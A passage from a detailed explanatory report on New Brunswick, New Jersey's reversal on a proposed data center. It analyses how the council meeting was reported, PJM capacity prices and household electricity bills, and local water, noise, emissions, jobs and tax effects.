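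Other mistakes were smaller. The Central Jerseyan passage in The Daily PoliticusUSA puts the meeting on Tuesday, but it was on Wednesday. A longer version of the Agence France-Presse story, Manchester Times' *New Jersey city spurns data center as defiance spreads*, correctly introduces Kratovil as a candidate for mayor but later calls him "the New Brunswick mayor". A March article on a congressional campaign's website, Winder for Congress' *This N.J. farming town is fighting back*, reports that residents were worried about losing green space and that the site "will now remain a park", but the site was a former automotive plant.

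The most important error is in the order of events. The Central Jerseyan and the Winder article both make the evening sound like a debate that the residents won. In the Central Jerseyan's version, speaker after speaker urged the council to reject the data center, and by the end of the meeting it had done so. In the Winder article, residents packed a meeting and raised concerns before officials backed off. But Dziobek told Agence France-Presse that the council announced the change before it opened the floor, and Jersey Digs describes an announcement that "upended what many attendees expected to be a contentious city council meeting".

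Given the actual order of events, the protesters deserve plenty of credit for what they did before the hearing began. Activists in other towns would have learned little from the speeches about how New Brunswick got the data center cancelled.

### Why the council gave way so quickly

The city administration had made up its mind by the time the council reached the item, but it is not known when. Dominguez's request was short, and the park requirement could be copied from the 2020 plan, so the staff could have drafted the amendment days earlier or that same afternoon, as the crowd formed outside. According to Business Insider, hundreds of people had also gone to City Hall in San Marcos, Texas, the day before to oppose a data center, and the council there debated for nearly nine hours before dropping it. New Brunswick's council took less than an hour because the administration had already decided.

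Public opposition is the best-supported explanation for the cancellation, since it was the only thing known to have changed after the first reading. Mayor Cahill did not seem to have turned against data centers in principle. In April he told Agence France-Presse that they had become critical to modern economies and that communities were "grappling with how to integrate them locally", which is consistent with his having dropped the project because people disliked it.

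It is harder to separate the crowd's effect that night from the effect of the week before. Officials may have reacted to emails, flyers or objections at the planning board, and the board may have recommended the change. Kratovil credited "fast action by the community", as he could be expected to. The size of the crowd did at least make it unattractive to proceed without the change, because a hearing at which 300 people each spoke for two minutes would have lasted ten hours.

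Many people have also pointed to the coming election, and the circumstances fit. New Brunswick votes so heavily for Democrats that the party's June primary effectively chooses the mayor. Kratovil began his campaign for that primary in March and cited the defeat of the data center in his launch speech, according to WRSU's *Charlie Kratovil announces campaign for New Brunswick mayor*. Three of the five council members were on the same ballot. Few people vote in these contests. Cahill won the primary, which drew only about 2,500 votes for mayor, based on figures in *Cahill wins Democratic primary for 10th term as New Brunswick mayor* (Seewald, 2026). A crowd of 300 equals about 12 percent of that total, although many of the students and visitors in it could not or would not have voted in the city.

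The electoral explanation is still an inference. No official has mentioned the primary as a reason, though one who had acted for that reason would be unlikely to admit it. Kratovil had not yet announced his candidacy when the council voted. He had taken 23 percent of the vote in each of his two earlier campaigns, so in February he would not have looked like a serious threat to a mayor who had held office since the early 1990s. The election probably made officials less willing to defend an unpopular data center, but they might well have dropped it even if there had been no election that year.

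The owner could also have asked the city to drop the data center to protect the rest of the project. Amzak has not commented, and the only evidence for this is that it would have made sense.

The last explanation is that the city had little to lose by giving up the data center. This cannot explain why the city changed its mind, because it was equally true on 4 February, when the council passed the plan with the data center included. But it helps to explain why modest pressure was enough.

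The argument over housing that evening is a rough test of this, because the council faced much the same crowd and the same primary four months away. Speakers asked the council to raise the share of affordable apartments from 10 percent to 20 percent, and it refused. Dominguez acknowledged that 20 percent was usual, but said the city had already exceeded its obligations. The city counted more than 3,750 affordable and subsidized homes, 22 percent of its housing stock, with another 561 on the way.

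The comparison is imperfect. The flyers and chants were about the data center, and the demand for more affordable housing seems to have had no campaign behind it. Meeting that demand would also have cost much more. Doubling the affordable share would have meant renting about 66 more apartments below market price, to tenants earning no more than 60 percent of the area's median income, in a project that had already failed once.

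## How data centers affect electricity bills

PSE&G charges households the same rates throughout its territory. The Jersey Avenue data center therefore could not have doubled electricity bills nearby, a fear Keating reported, without doubling them in Newark too.

People in New Brunswick still had good reason to connect data centers with their bills. Electricity prices had risen sharply the previous summer, and data centers were a major cause, though most of them were in other states.

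### From the power plant to the bill

An electricity bill in New Jersey mainly covers energy, capacity, transmission over high-voltage lines, and local wires. PJM calls on power plants roughly in order of cost, and the most expensive one needed at a given moment largely sets the energy price for all of them. A data center adds demand day and night, and whenever that makes PJM turn to a more expensive plant, everyone's energy costs a little more.

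The wholesale part of these costs averaged $114.50 per megawatt-hour across PJM in the first half of 2026, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, an independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuse. Energy accounted for $72.68 of that, transmission for $19.88 and capacity for $19.61. A megawatt-hour, or 1,000 kilowatt-hours, would supply a home for about a month and a half at 650 kilowatt-hours a month, the state regulator's figure for an average customer.

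Most households get a default electricity supply, which the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities (NJBPU) arranges through an auction every February. Suppliers bid a price per kilowatt-hour to serve a share of the state's households and small businesses for three years. The winners have to obtain the energy and capacity, so their bids reflect what they expect to pay in PJM's markets. Each auction covers a third of the demand, and contracts from the previous two years cover the rest. The utilities pass the cost on to customers without adding a profit, according to NJBPU (2026). PSE&G's winning price in February 2026 was 10.938 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, 650 kilowatt-hours would cost about $71, or two-fifths of the average PSE&G bill of $180.

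The three-year contracts soften swings in energy prices much more than swings in capacity prices. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the NJBPU, found that New Jersey's default supply had generally offered no long-term protection against changes in capacity costs. A jump in the capacity price can therefore raise household bills quickly.

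A data center in New Brunswick would have bought its electricity outside the household auction. Large commercial and industrial customers have their own auction, with one-year contracts and energy at the spot price. About 81 percent of their demand bypasses that auction because they negotiate privately with suppliers. The data center could have changed the cost of household supply only by changing PJM's wholesale prices.

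### How the capacity auction sets a price

PJM forecasts peak demand for a "delivery year", which runs from June to May, and adds a reserve in case plants break down or the weather is extreme. It then holds an auction to buy that much capacity, normally three years before the delivery year starts. The price is in dollars per megawatt-day, which is one megawatt of capacity for one day.

PJM pays every plant it selects the same price, including old plants that would have stayed open for much less. A small increase in demand can therefore add a lot to the total cost if it raises the price. In the July 2026 auction, PJM bought 138,318 megawatts, so each extra dollar in the daily price per megawatt would have added about $50 million to the annual cost.

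The capacity price is also very sensitive to shortages. PJM buys capacity using a demand curve, which sets the price it will pay at each level of supply. According to Lahvis and colleagues, the price reaches its maximum when supply falls to 99 percent of what PJM needs for reliability, drops to half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and reaches zero at 106 percent.

For the 2028/29 delivery year, 7 percent of the requirement is about 10,900 megawatts. Monitoring Analytics counted roughly twice that much data center demand, 21,470 megawatts, in the forecast for that year. Data centers could therefore move the price from one end of the curve to the other, even though they account for a fairly modest share of the region's electricity.

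So far, high prices have attracted few of the new power plants that are supposed to bring prices back down. A data center can open within two or three years, while gas projects have waited an average of 7.4 years after applying just to get an agreement to connect to PJM's grid. Gas turbine manufacturers also have long backlogs. PJM (2026) reported that forecast peak demand grew by about 2,000 megawatts between the two most recent auctions, but new plants and upgrades contributed only 525 megawatts in the July auction.

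### Capacity prices and household bills since 2024

The prices and total costs in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The data center figures are estimates by Monitoring Analytics. The dollar amounts for the first two years of estimates are calculated from percentages that Lahvis and colleagues report.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Data center demand in the forecast | Cost attributed to data centers |
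|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7,927 MW | $9.3 billion (64%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 11,993 MW | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17,071 MW | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21,470 MW | $6.3 billion (38%) |

New Jersey's capacity price for 2024/25 was $53.60, well above the price for PJM as a whole. The state has often paid extra because transmission lines can bring in only a limited amount of power at peak times. When the shortage spread to the whole region, New Jersey's price merged with the common price, which it has paid since 2025/26. The state's price therefore rose fivefold in one year, while the regional price rose ninefold.

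Prices have been nearly flat since 2026/27 because the federal energy regulator approved a cap that PJM worked out with the region's governors. Without the cap, the price for 2028/29 would have been $554.72, according to a PJM simulation cited in OPIS's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time*. The total would have been $29.7 billion, the trade news site Utility Dive reported. Even with the price at the cap, PJM fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement.

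The first big increase in electricity bills reached New Jersey households in June 2025. CBS News reported that the average PSE&G bill would rise by more than $26 a month, or 17 percent, and that bills from the state's three other regulated utilities would rise by 17 to 20 percent. Agence France-Presse was referring to this increase when it wrote in the Taipei Times that data centers had contributed to a nearly 17 percent jump in household energy costs.

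Bills changed much less the following year. On 12 February 2026, three days after residents learned of the Jersey Avenue data center, the NJBPU announced that the average PSE&G bill would fall 1.8 percent in June, from $183.46 to $180.23, before the bill credits that Governor Mikie Sherrill had ordered in January. Bills in the rest of the state would change by less than 2 percent in either direction. The residents who went to City Hall were still paying the higher rates from 2025, but they did not face a second large increase.

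The higher capacity price would explain between $7 and $20 of the $26 increase if suppliers had to secure between one and three kilowatts for a home that uses 650 kilowatt-hours a month. New Jersey's capacity price rose by $216 per megawatt-day, or $6.58 a month for each kilowatt that a supplier has to secure. The home draws 0.9 kilowatts on average, but it draws more on the hot afternoons when demand across PJM tends to peak.

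### How much of the increase comes from data centers

Monitoring Analytics estimates the effect of data centers by removing them from the demand forecast and calculating what each auction would have cost without them. It attributes the difference between that figure and the actual cost to data centers. Over four auctions, the difference comes to $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all capacity charges.

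Customers got little extra capacity for the additional money. In the comparison for the 2026/27 auction, data centers raised the cost of capacity by 82 percent but increased the amount PJM bought by only 0.7 percent. Most of the additional money went to existing plants.

The share of the cost attributed to data centers has fallen from 64 percent to 38 percent, even though their forecast demand has nearly tripled. The cap lowers this share by holding down the actual price, which narrows the gap between the auction with data centers and the one without them. With no cap, according to Lahvis and colleagues, data centers would have raised the cost by 278 percent for 2026/27 and 283 percent for 2027/28, and accounted for about 74 percent of the total in both years.

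Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in costs attributed to data centers for 2027/28 was for ones that developers had yet to build. Households will pay this cost whether or not those data centers open on time. Forecasts of demand from new large customers have been wrong in both directions. In the summer of 2025, that demand was 12 percent below the forecast in PSE&G's territory and 12 percent above it in the territory of Dominion, Virginia's main utility.

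Factors other than data centers also raised capacity costs. By the monitor's figures, capacity for 2025/26 would have cost about $5.4 billion without data centers, more than twice as much as the year before. Part of that increase came from Dominion's return to the auction after several years of arranging its own capacity. PJM had also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which reduced the amount of capacity they could sell.

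The method also involves a choice about what to blame. In a market this tight, removing any 20,000 megawatts of demand, from servers or air conditioners, would have lowered the price a great deal. Data centers get the blame because they are new and the market would probably have coped with the older demand. That seems reasonable, since PJM, which has disagreed with its monitor about much else, expected data centers to account for about 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth in peak demand between 2024 and 2030. But slow power plant construction is as much a part of the explanation as fast data center construction.

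According to the monitor, data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to the wholesale price of power in the first half of 2026 through capacity costs alone, or 9.7 percent of the total. For January through July, the figure was $10.48, or 9 percent (Utility Dive, 2026). For a home that uses 650 kilowatt-hours a month, $11.11 per megawatt-hour is about $7 a month. Homes that use a lot of power at peak times probably paid more.

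Data centers seem to account for about three-quarters of the rise in capacity costs that contributed to the $26 increase in 2025. That would make them responsible for between $5 and $15 of the $26, so Agence France-Presse's word "contributing" was fair.

These figures leave out energy and transmission. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data centers had raised those costs too. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the price of energy rose by $23 per megawatt-hour, while capacity rose by $13. But data centers can hardly be the main reason energy prices rose. The average energy cost was $56 in December, $155 in January and $40 in March, and the number of servers did not rise and fall that sharply over one winter. Data centers may well have pushed the January price higher by adding demand when supply was already tight.

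### What the Jersey Avenue building would have added

The building has no published power figure, so any estimate depends on an assumption. At 100 to 300 watts per square foot, its 27,000 square feet would draw 2.7 to 8.1 megawatts. This range is generous, since the ratios for Piscataway and Vineland are about 50 and 125 watts per square foot.

PJM expected demand to peak at about 156,000 megawatts in summer 2026. The building would have added one part in 19,000 to that peak if it drew 8.1 megawatts, or one part in 58,000 if it drew 2.7 megawatts.

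The simplest estimate assumes that the building would have cost other customers as much per megawatt as the average data center. The monitor attributes $6.3 billion to 21,470 megawatts for 2028/29, or about $293,000 per megawatt per year. At that rate, the building's share would have been between $0.8 million and $2.4 million a year. PJM's customers used about 821 million megawatt-hours in the year to June 2026, so the higher figure works out to 0.3 cents per megawatt-hour. The household using 650 kilowatt-hours a month would have paid about 2 cents more a year.

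An average could understate the effect, because the demand curve is so steep. A harsher test is to suppose that there was no price cap, that no power plant responded to the extra demand, and that the market was on the steepest part of the curve:

1. The maximum price would be about $555 per megawatt-day. This is the price in PJM's simulation without the cap, and supply was so short that it must have been at the top of the curve.
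2. The price falls by half of that, $277, over 2.5 percent of the requirement, or 3,900 megawatts. Each additional megawatt of demand therefore raises it by about 7 cents.
3. An 8.1-megawatt data center would raise it by 58 cents per megawatt-day.
4. PJM would pay that on all 138,318 megawatts, every day of the year, which comes to $29 million.
5. Spread over 821 million megawatt-hours, $29 million is 3.5 cents per megawatt-hour, or 2.3 cents a month for the household.

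The data center's energy use would also raise the household's bill. Running at full power all year, the building would use 71,000 megawatt-hours, or 0.009 percent of PJM's total. If energy prices rose five times as fast as demand, another generous assumption, the household would pay 2 cents more a month.

The total is a little over 4 cents a month. For a home that uses a lot of electricity at peak times, the capacity part might be three times as large, which would raise the total to about 9 cents. Doubling a $180 bill would take an increase 2,000 times that size.

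The data center would probably have had no effect on capacity prices for several years. PJM had already set the price through May 2028 by the time residents heard about the project. The price for the following year hit the cap, so another 8.1 megawatts of demand would have increased the shortage from 6,831 to 6,839 megawatts and left the price at $325. The cap also applies to the auction for 2029/30, which PJM scheduled for December 2026. Customers would have had a very slightly less reliable grid, and they might also have paid for a little of the extra capacity that PJM planned to buy separately to make up the shortage.

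### Small loads and local wires

The best objection to this arithmetic is that developers could use it to excuse almost any data center. Matching all the data center demand in PJM's latest forecast would take about 2,650 buildings of 8.1 megawatts, and the developer of each one could truthfully say that the building made no difference to anyone's bill. Knapp reported that residents made a similar argument.

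The harsher test gives their argument some support. Four cents a month is negligible for a household, but $29 million a year is a lot for one small building to cost everyone else. The building's own electricity would have cost about $8 million at wholesale prices. Most of the $29 million would have been a transfer from customers to power plant owners rather than a waste of resources, but customers would still have paid it. The regional cost would have been far lower under the cap, or if the building had been like the average data center in the monitor's estimate.

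This is a good argument for a rule that covers all data centers, such as making them pay for the capacity they need. Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take them out of the main auction and buy capacity for them separately, so that their demand no longer sets the price for households. But such a rule could easily leave out small data centers. PJM considers only new customers of 50 megawatts or more when it decides which large customers to count as firm demand in its forecast. That is at least six times the size of the one proposed in New Brunswick.

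Upgrading local wires can be expensive even when a data center's effect on the regional market is tiny. Supplying several megawatts to one address might require a new cable from the substation or a bigger transformer inside it. PSE&G has not published an estimate for Jersey Avenue. Suppose an upgrade cost $10 million, the data center paid none of it, and PSE&G recovered $1 million a year from its customers. PSE&G has more than two million electricity customers, so each would pay less than 50 cents a year on average.

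That could be more than the building's combined effect on capacity and energy prices, so residents would have been right to ask who would pay. The customer who needs an upgrade often pays for at least part of it. Hayes reported that New Jersey has since passed a law requiring large data centers to pay for the grid upgrades they need.

### Whether new demand can lower rates

Data centers can also lower rates, in principle. A utility's wires cost about the same however much electricity they carry, as long as they have spare capacity. A new customer who uses that capacity pays part of the cost, which leaves less for everyone else to pay.

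The Jersey Avenue building might have lowered other customers' bills slightly. At PJM's average transmission cost of about $20 per megawatt-hour, an 8.1-megawatt data center would have paid $1.4 million a year toward the high-voltage grid. If it needed no new lines, and if the whole saving went to PSE&G's customers, each of them would have saved less than 70 cents a year, which is about as small as the possible costs.

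This effect may be smaller in New Jersey than in some other states. Where a utility owns its power plants, a new customer can help pay for the plants as well as the wires. New Jersey separated power generation from distribution after 1999, and its suppliers buy power at market prices. New demand can spread the cost of the wires, but it also raises the market price of energy and capacity when supply is tight.

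Research on flexible data centers comes closest to a case for lower costs in PJM. In a March 2026 study that Lahvis and colleagues summarize, Yury Dvorkin and Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, modeled the cost of building and running the region's power system with different numbers of data centers and power plants connected. The modeled system cost $15 billion to $16 billion a year less when data centers could connect sooner by accepting cuts during power shortages than when every data center had a guaranteed supply.

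The study compares two ways of connecting data centers, not grids with and without them, so it cannot show that data centers make electricity cheaper. The saving also depends on data center owners agreeing to cut their electricity use and on regulators passing the benefit on to households. Lahvis and colleagues expect even flexible data centers to push up average energy prices, because supply would be tight for more hours.

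The cuts might not have to be large. In a 2025 study, Norris estimated that PJM could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers cut their electricity use by an average of 0.25 percent over a year. Nobody said whether the Jersey Avenue data center would have operated under such terms.

### Data centers in other states

Silverman told Hayes that most of the effect of data centers on New Jersey's electricity prices comes from out of state. He called Virginia, Ohio and Indiana the region's data center powerhouses and said that data centers were also far more common in Pennsylvania than in New Jersey. Consistent with his account, PJM forecasts that demand will grow fastest in Dominion's territory and in the western part of the region.

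Living far from a data center does little to protect a household from higher bills because of how the capacity auction sets prices. When the whole region is short of power plants, the 	capacity price is the same everywhere, so a megawatt of new demand in Ohio costs a New Brunswick household as much as a megawatt on Jersey Avenue. Location matters for local wires, and it would matter more for capacity prices if New Jersey again had a higher price of its own, as it did in 2024/25.

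If the developer had built the same data center in Pennsylvania, New Brunswick's residents would have faced almost the same increase in capacity prices. The council's vote could protect them from that increase only if it kept the data center out of PJM's territory, or if so many other places refused data centers that the regional forecast changed.

The protesters were right that data centers had raised their bills. By 2026, data centers were adding at least several dollars a month to an average household's bill, and PJM's forecast pointed to further increases. But all the data centers in the region together had not come close to doubling anyone's bill, and the one planned for New Brunswick would probably have changed a household's bill by less than a dollar a year.

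## Water, noise, jobs and tax revenue

A data center's demand for electricity can raise bills in thirteen states, but its fan noise and exhaust affect only its neighbors. Nobody published engineering plans for the New Brunswick building, so the best evidence of what living beside it would have been like comes from two projects in southern New Jersey. American Tower, a company that owns cell towers, proposed a 17,000-square-foot data center next to homes in East Greenwich. DataOne is building one of the largest AI data centers on the East Coast in Vineland.

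The East Greenwich project is much closer in size. American Tower planned for 4 megawatts there, or about 235 watts per square foot. At the same density, the New Brunswick building would need 6.4 megawatts.

A building full of the newest AI racks could draw more than the 6.4 megawatts assumed in the estimates below. DataOne's latest plan for Vineland cut the floor area from 2.4 million square feet to less than 718,000, according to WHYY's *Vineland residents are protesting AI data center as concerns mount over noise*, although other outlets kept reporting the larger figure. At 300 megawatts, the smaller Vineland building would draw more than 400 watts per square foot. The 27,000-square-foot New Brunswick building would need 11 megawatts at that density, and the higher estimate of what it would add to a household's monthly electricity bill would rise from 4 cents to about 6.

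### Water

Evaporative cooling removes heat from a data center the way sweat removes it from skin. A liter of water carries off about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat as it evaporates, so a data center that relied on evaporation alone would lose about 1.5 liters for every kilowatt-hour of electricity it used. It would need somewhat more water than that, because operators have to flush out the minerals the water leaves behind.

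A closed-loop system circulates the same water between the servers and outdoor coolers, where fans blow air over the pipes. It consumes very little water but needs more fans and usually more electricity. The term "closed-loop" can be misleading because an operator may still spray water on the outside of the coolers in hot weather, as DataOne plans to do in Vineland.

Many data centers use little or no evaporative cooling for much of the year. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that American data centers directly consumed 66 billion liters of water in 2023 and used 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, or a little under 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour. The table applies three rates of water use to a 6.4-megawatt building running at full power.

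| Cooling | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Gallons per day in New Brunswick |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporation alone | 1.5 | 61,000 |
| National average, 2023 | 0.38 | 15,000 |
| Closed loop with misting, as planned in Vineland | 0.01 | 470 |

The council approved 660 apartments on the same site. If each used 150 gallons of water a day, they would use 99,000 gallons a day in total, more than the data center in any of the three cases. Ben Dziobek predicted that the data center's water use would be "off the charts," which was wrong for a building of this size unless the apartments' use would also count as "off the charts."

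Opponents of data centers often quote a figure of 5 million gallons a day, which WHYY gives as the most that a hyperscale data center, one built on the scale of the largest technology companies, can consume. Evaporating that much water would remove the heat from about 525 megawatts of servers, so the figure describes an extremely large site that relies on evaporation for cooling. It is about 80 times the highest estimate for New Brunswick. WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing* reports an engineer's testimony that the Vineland project would need about 8 million gallons a year. That is less than two days' use at 5 million gallons a day.

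Vineland's water utility supplies more than 3 billion gallons a year, so the data center would take about 0.3 percent of it. The share would be higher in summer, since the misting runs only on very hot days. If the data center used all 8 million gallons over 60 days, it would take about 1.6 percent of an average day's supply on each of those days. That is still modest, but a resident told WHYY that people in the area sometimes have to ration water in hot weather.

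DataOne has given people some reason to distrust its figures. In January 2026 its chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, told a town hall that the data center would not consume water for cooling, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A massive and controversial AI data center is under construction*. He later said it would need up to 20 million gallons a year, which the company would extract from the air using waste heat from its gas engines. DataOne then dropped the engines, which would have supplied the heat, and turned to the city's water supply. Each change had an engineering explanation, but a resident who relied on the first answer would have been badly misinformed.

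In East Greenwich, American Tower left the water-use field of its application blank, according to Protect East Greenwich, a website run by opponents. The website warns that similar data centers use millions of gallons a year. Cooling 4 megawatts by evaporation alone would take about 14 million. But American Tower's equipment list included 20 air-cooled chillers and no cooling tower, the usual machine for evaporating water, so the true figure was probably much lower, though the opponents were right to ask for it.

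Reducing a data center's water use can make it noisier. If the New Brunswick council had insisted on almost no water use, the data center would probably have had more fans.

### Noise beside homes

The most detailed evidence about noise from a small data center comes from American Tower's own consultants. In *ATC Mount Royal Data Storage Facility, East Greenwich Township, NJ*, Conaway and Poling (2026) modeled a building with 28 chillers, ten cooling units for its electrical equipment and five backup generators. The chillers and cooling units would run day and night. Three-story apartment buildings stood on one side of the site and the New Jersey Turnpike on another.

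New Jersey limits continuous noise from commercial property to 65 decibels at neighboring homes during the day and 50 decibels between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. The consultants predicted exactly 50 decibels at five of the nine homes they modeled and 48 or less at the others, so the project would have met the night limit with no margin.

The noise estimate was a software prediction for an unbuilt data center. The consultants assumed that every machine was running at full capacity, every home was downwind and the trees had no leaves, which should make the estimate too high. But they had to estimate the noise from the ten cooling units because the manufacturer had no data. An increase of half a decibel could have put some homes over the limit.

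A New Brunswick building with 60 percent more power and proportionally more equipment would produce about 2 decibels more noise. At the same distances, the noise at the nearest homes would be 52 decibels, which is above the night limit. Placing the machines about a quarter farther away would bring it back to 50, as would quieter fans or a good wall. On 22 acres, the developer could probably have met the limit, but only by designing the site with noise in mind.

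Meeting the limit might not have satisfied the neighbors. The World Health Organization's 2009 guideline for Europe recommends an average of no more than 40 decibels outside homes at night, and people generally hear a 10-decibel increase as a doubling of loudness. Standard decibel readings also give less weight to low frequencies, so they can understate a rumble. New Jersey therefore sets separate limits for different frequency bands, and the consultants expected the East Greenwich project to meet those too.

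Opponents in East Greenwich exaggerated how loud and how close the data center would be. Their petition, *Stop the East Greenwich Data Center In a Residential Zone* (Lam), warned that the backup generators might be as loud as 104 decibels, nearly as loud as a chainsaw. That figure is a generator's sound power at the source. The consultants predicted 58 decibels at the nearest home with all five generators running. The opponents also put the data center 50 feet from people's windows, but in their own source, 50 feet is the distance from the windows to the property line. The building would have stood another 42 feet back, with the noisy equipment behind it.

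American Tower planned to test the generators one at a time, a few times a year, during the day. In New Brunswick, daytime tests would have let people sleep but might have disturbed the middle school next door. During a power cut, all the generators could run at once, and the state's noise limits would not apply.

### The hum in Vineland

Vineland is a farming and residential community about 40 miles south of Philadelphia. DataOne is building the data center there for Nebius, a Dutch company that has a $17 billion deal to supply computing power to Microsoft. The planning board approved the first phase in June 2024 with little public comment, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey Neighbors Sue Over Humming Noise From Data Center*.

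Residents started complaining after the machinery arrived. One man told the January town hall that he heard a rumble from about a mile away whenever he woke at two, three or four in the morning. Another resident compared it to a hovering helicopter. Johnson (2026), in *Vineland's data center fight continues after approval vote*, described a constant hum that shook the windows of a family's house a mile from the site.

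The company said at one point that it fully complied with the city's noise limits, according to 6abc's *Residents raise concerns about humming noise near South Jersey data center*. But two neighbors say in a lawsuit that county health inspectors issued a violation notice on 10 March 2026 for nighttime noise above 50 decibels. Developers called the noise temporary and blamed construction. Beyney promised earth banks, trees and mufflers, and said that DataOne had bought most of the homes within a few hundred feet to house its employees.

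Much of the noise probably came from gas generators. DataOne wanted to generate 85 percent of its electricity itself, but its permanent power plant was not ready, so it brought in generators the size of tractor-trailers. It had 16 running by October 2025 and 62 by June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Families who can't sleep near a New Jersey data center* (2026). Residents reported that the noise grew worse over that period, which fits this explanation, though the cooling equipment was expanding too.

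On 2 December, three homeowners filed a proposed class action against DataOne, Nebius and Microsoft. They claim nuisance, negligence and trespass, and want compensation and an order to stop the noise, according to their lawyers, Lieff Cabraser (2026). In the complaint, they allege that someone told the planning board in 2024 that data centers "almost have no noise to them at all". No court has ruled on the claims. Microsoft said it expected its suppliers to meet their legal obligations. DataOne and Nebius declined to comment.

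The number of complaints, and the distances they come from, make it hard to believe that the neighbors are imagining the hum. But Vineland is a poor model for the noise a data center would have made in New Brunswick. PSE&G would probably have supplied a data center of a few megawatts from its network, so the generators would have run only during tests and power cuts. Only the noise from the fans and chillers is comparable, and East Greenwich is a better guide to that.

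### Exhaust and carbon emissions

Generators that burn diesel or gas emit nitrogen oxides, which form smog and are linked to asthma, heart attacks and early death. Xiaomeng Jin, an environmental scientist at Rutgers, estimated that DataOne's generators had emitted about 140 tons by the time regulators intervened, according to Floodlight's *NJ data center emitted staggering amounts of air pollution* (2026). That would place the site among the state's five largest sources in 2025. At full use, the 62 generators could emit more than 1,500 tons a year, nearly twice what New Jersey's largest source is permitted to emit.

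These calculations are based on technical records, not measurements of the air outside people's homes. They suggest a serious pollution problem, but nobody has shown that the generators made anyone in Vineland ill. Two schools are roughly a mile from the site, according to Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'*.

DataOne had no permit for any of the generators. The state fined it more than $1 million in September, the largest penalty New Jersey had ever imposed on a data center, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026). State inspectors did not see the generators when they visited in December 2025, although maintenance logs suggest that the first ones had started running that October. After the fine, DataOne asked to keep 58 of them running until its permanent plant was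 ready, and the state is allowing that while it considers the request.

The permanent plant will use fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit far fewer nitrogen oxides, and the manufacturer says they are quieter than a hair dryer. But they would still release about 2.19 billion pounds of carbon dioxide a year, or about 830 pounds per megawatt-hour, which is close to what an efficient gas power plant emits. Beyney had earlier compared the project's pollution, under a plan that included carbon capture, to that of 200 cows. The fuel cells would emit about a million tons of carbon dioxide a year, while 200 cows produce methane equivalent to perhaps 600 tons.

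Vineland's planning board approved the fuel cells and a 1.5-million-gallon tank of liquefied gas 8 to 1, after a hearing where no member of the public spoke in favor. According to WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan*, members argued that the zoning permitted the project and it needed no exceptions. New Brunswick's planning board could have made the same argument to residents if the redevelopment plan had allowed data centers.

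In proportion to American Tower's five diesel generators, the New Brunswick data center would have had eight. If the operator had tested each at full power for an hour a month, and they had emitted nitrogen oxides at the federal limit for large new diesel generators, the tests would have produced about a ton a year. Running the whole building on diesel for a day during a blackout would have added roughly another ton. A ton a year is less than one percent of the estimate for Vineland, but the generators would have released it beside homes and a school, so the position of the exhaust stacks and the timing of the tests would have mattered.

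### Jobs

Construction workers have the most to gain from a data center. Jason Cary, who represents electricians in the Philadelphia suburbs, told a meeting in East Vincent Township, Pennsylvania, that blocking one "stops high-paying construction jobs coming to the area". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that people in the crowd shouted at him to get out. He also said his members were scared to speak in favor. Meetings like the one in New Brunswick may therefore make opposition look closer to unanimous than it is.

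A data center employs few people once it opens. Virginia's legislative audit commission reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot center had about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction but about 50 full-time workers afterward. In Vineland, DataOne promises more than 200 permanent jobs, or about two for every three megawatts.

The New Brunswick data center would have had five permanent jobs at Virginia's ratio and four at Vineland's. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time employees, so the real number might have been slightly higher, or lower if the operator ran the building remotely. It would probably have been fewer than ten.

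One New Brunswick resident thought thousands of jobs would have justified the project. That was a reasonable condition, but no data center on this site could have met it. At Vineland's ratio of jobs to megawatts, 2,000 permanent jobs would require 3,000 megawatts, ten times Vineland's capacity.

The loss of construction work was also small. The apartments and small warehouses would need builders with or without the data center, and the developer could build another commercial building in its place. That building might well employ more people, since even a modest workshop or food business could need more than ten workers in 27,000 square feet.

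### Tax revenue, derelict land and local computing

The tax argument for data centers is stronger than the jobs argument. A data center is an expensive building that adds no children to the local schools and few cars to the road. Beyney made a similar point about traffic when he compared his project with an Amazon warehouse, which would have hundreds of trucks coming and going all day.

New Jersey towns get less tax revenue from data centers than some other places do, because they tax land and buildings but generally not business equipment. Local governments in northern Virginia collect a great deal of money by taxing the computers. New Brunswick would have collected no tax on the servers, which would probably have been the most valuable things on the site.

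Many developers also negotiate a payment in lieu of taxes, paying the town an agreed sum instead of ordinary property tax. New Jersey's long-term agreements generally set the payment at no less than 2 percent of a project's cost or 10 percent of its annual revenue. If the data center had cost $10 million per megawatt before servers, a fairly typical price, 2 percent would have been about $1.3 million a year, or about $23 per resident, a useful but modest sum for the city. The city would have kept nearly all of it, with a small share going to the county and none directly to the schools. The city never said how much it expected to receive.

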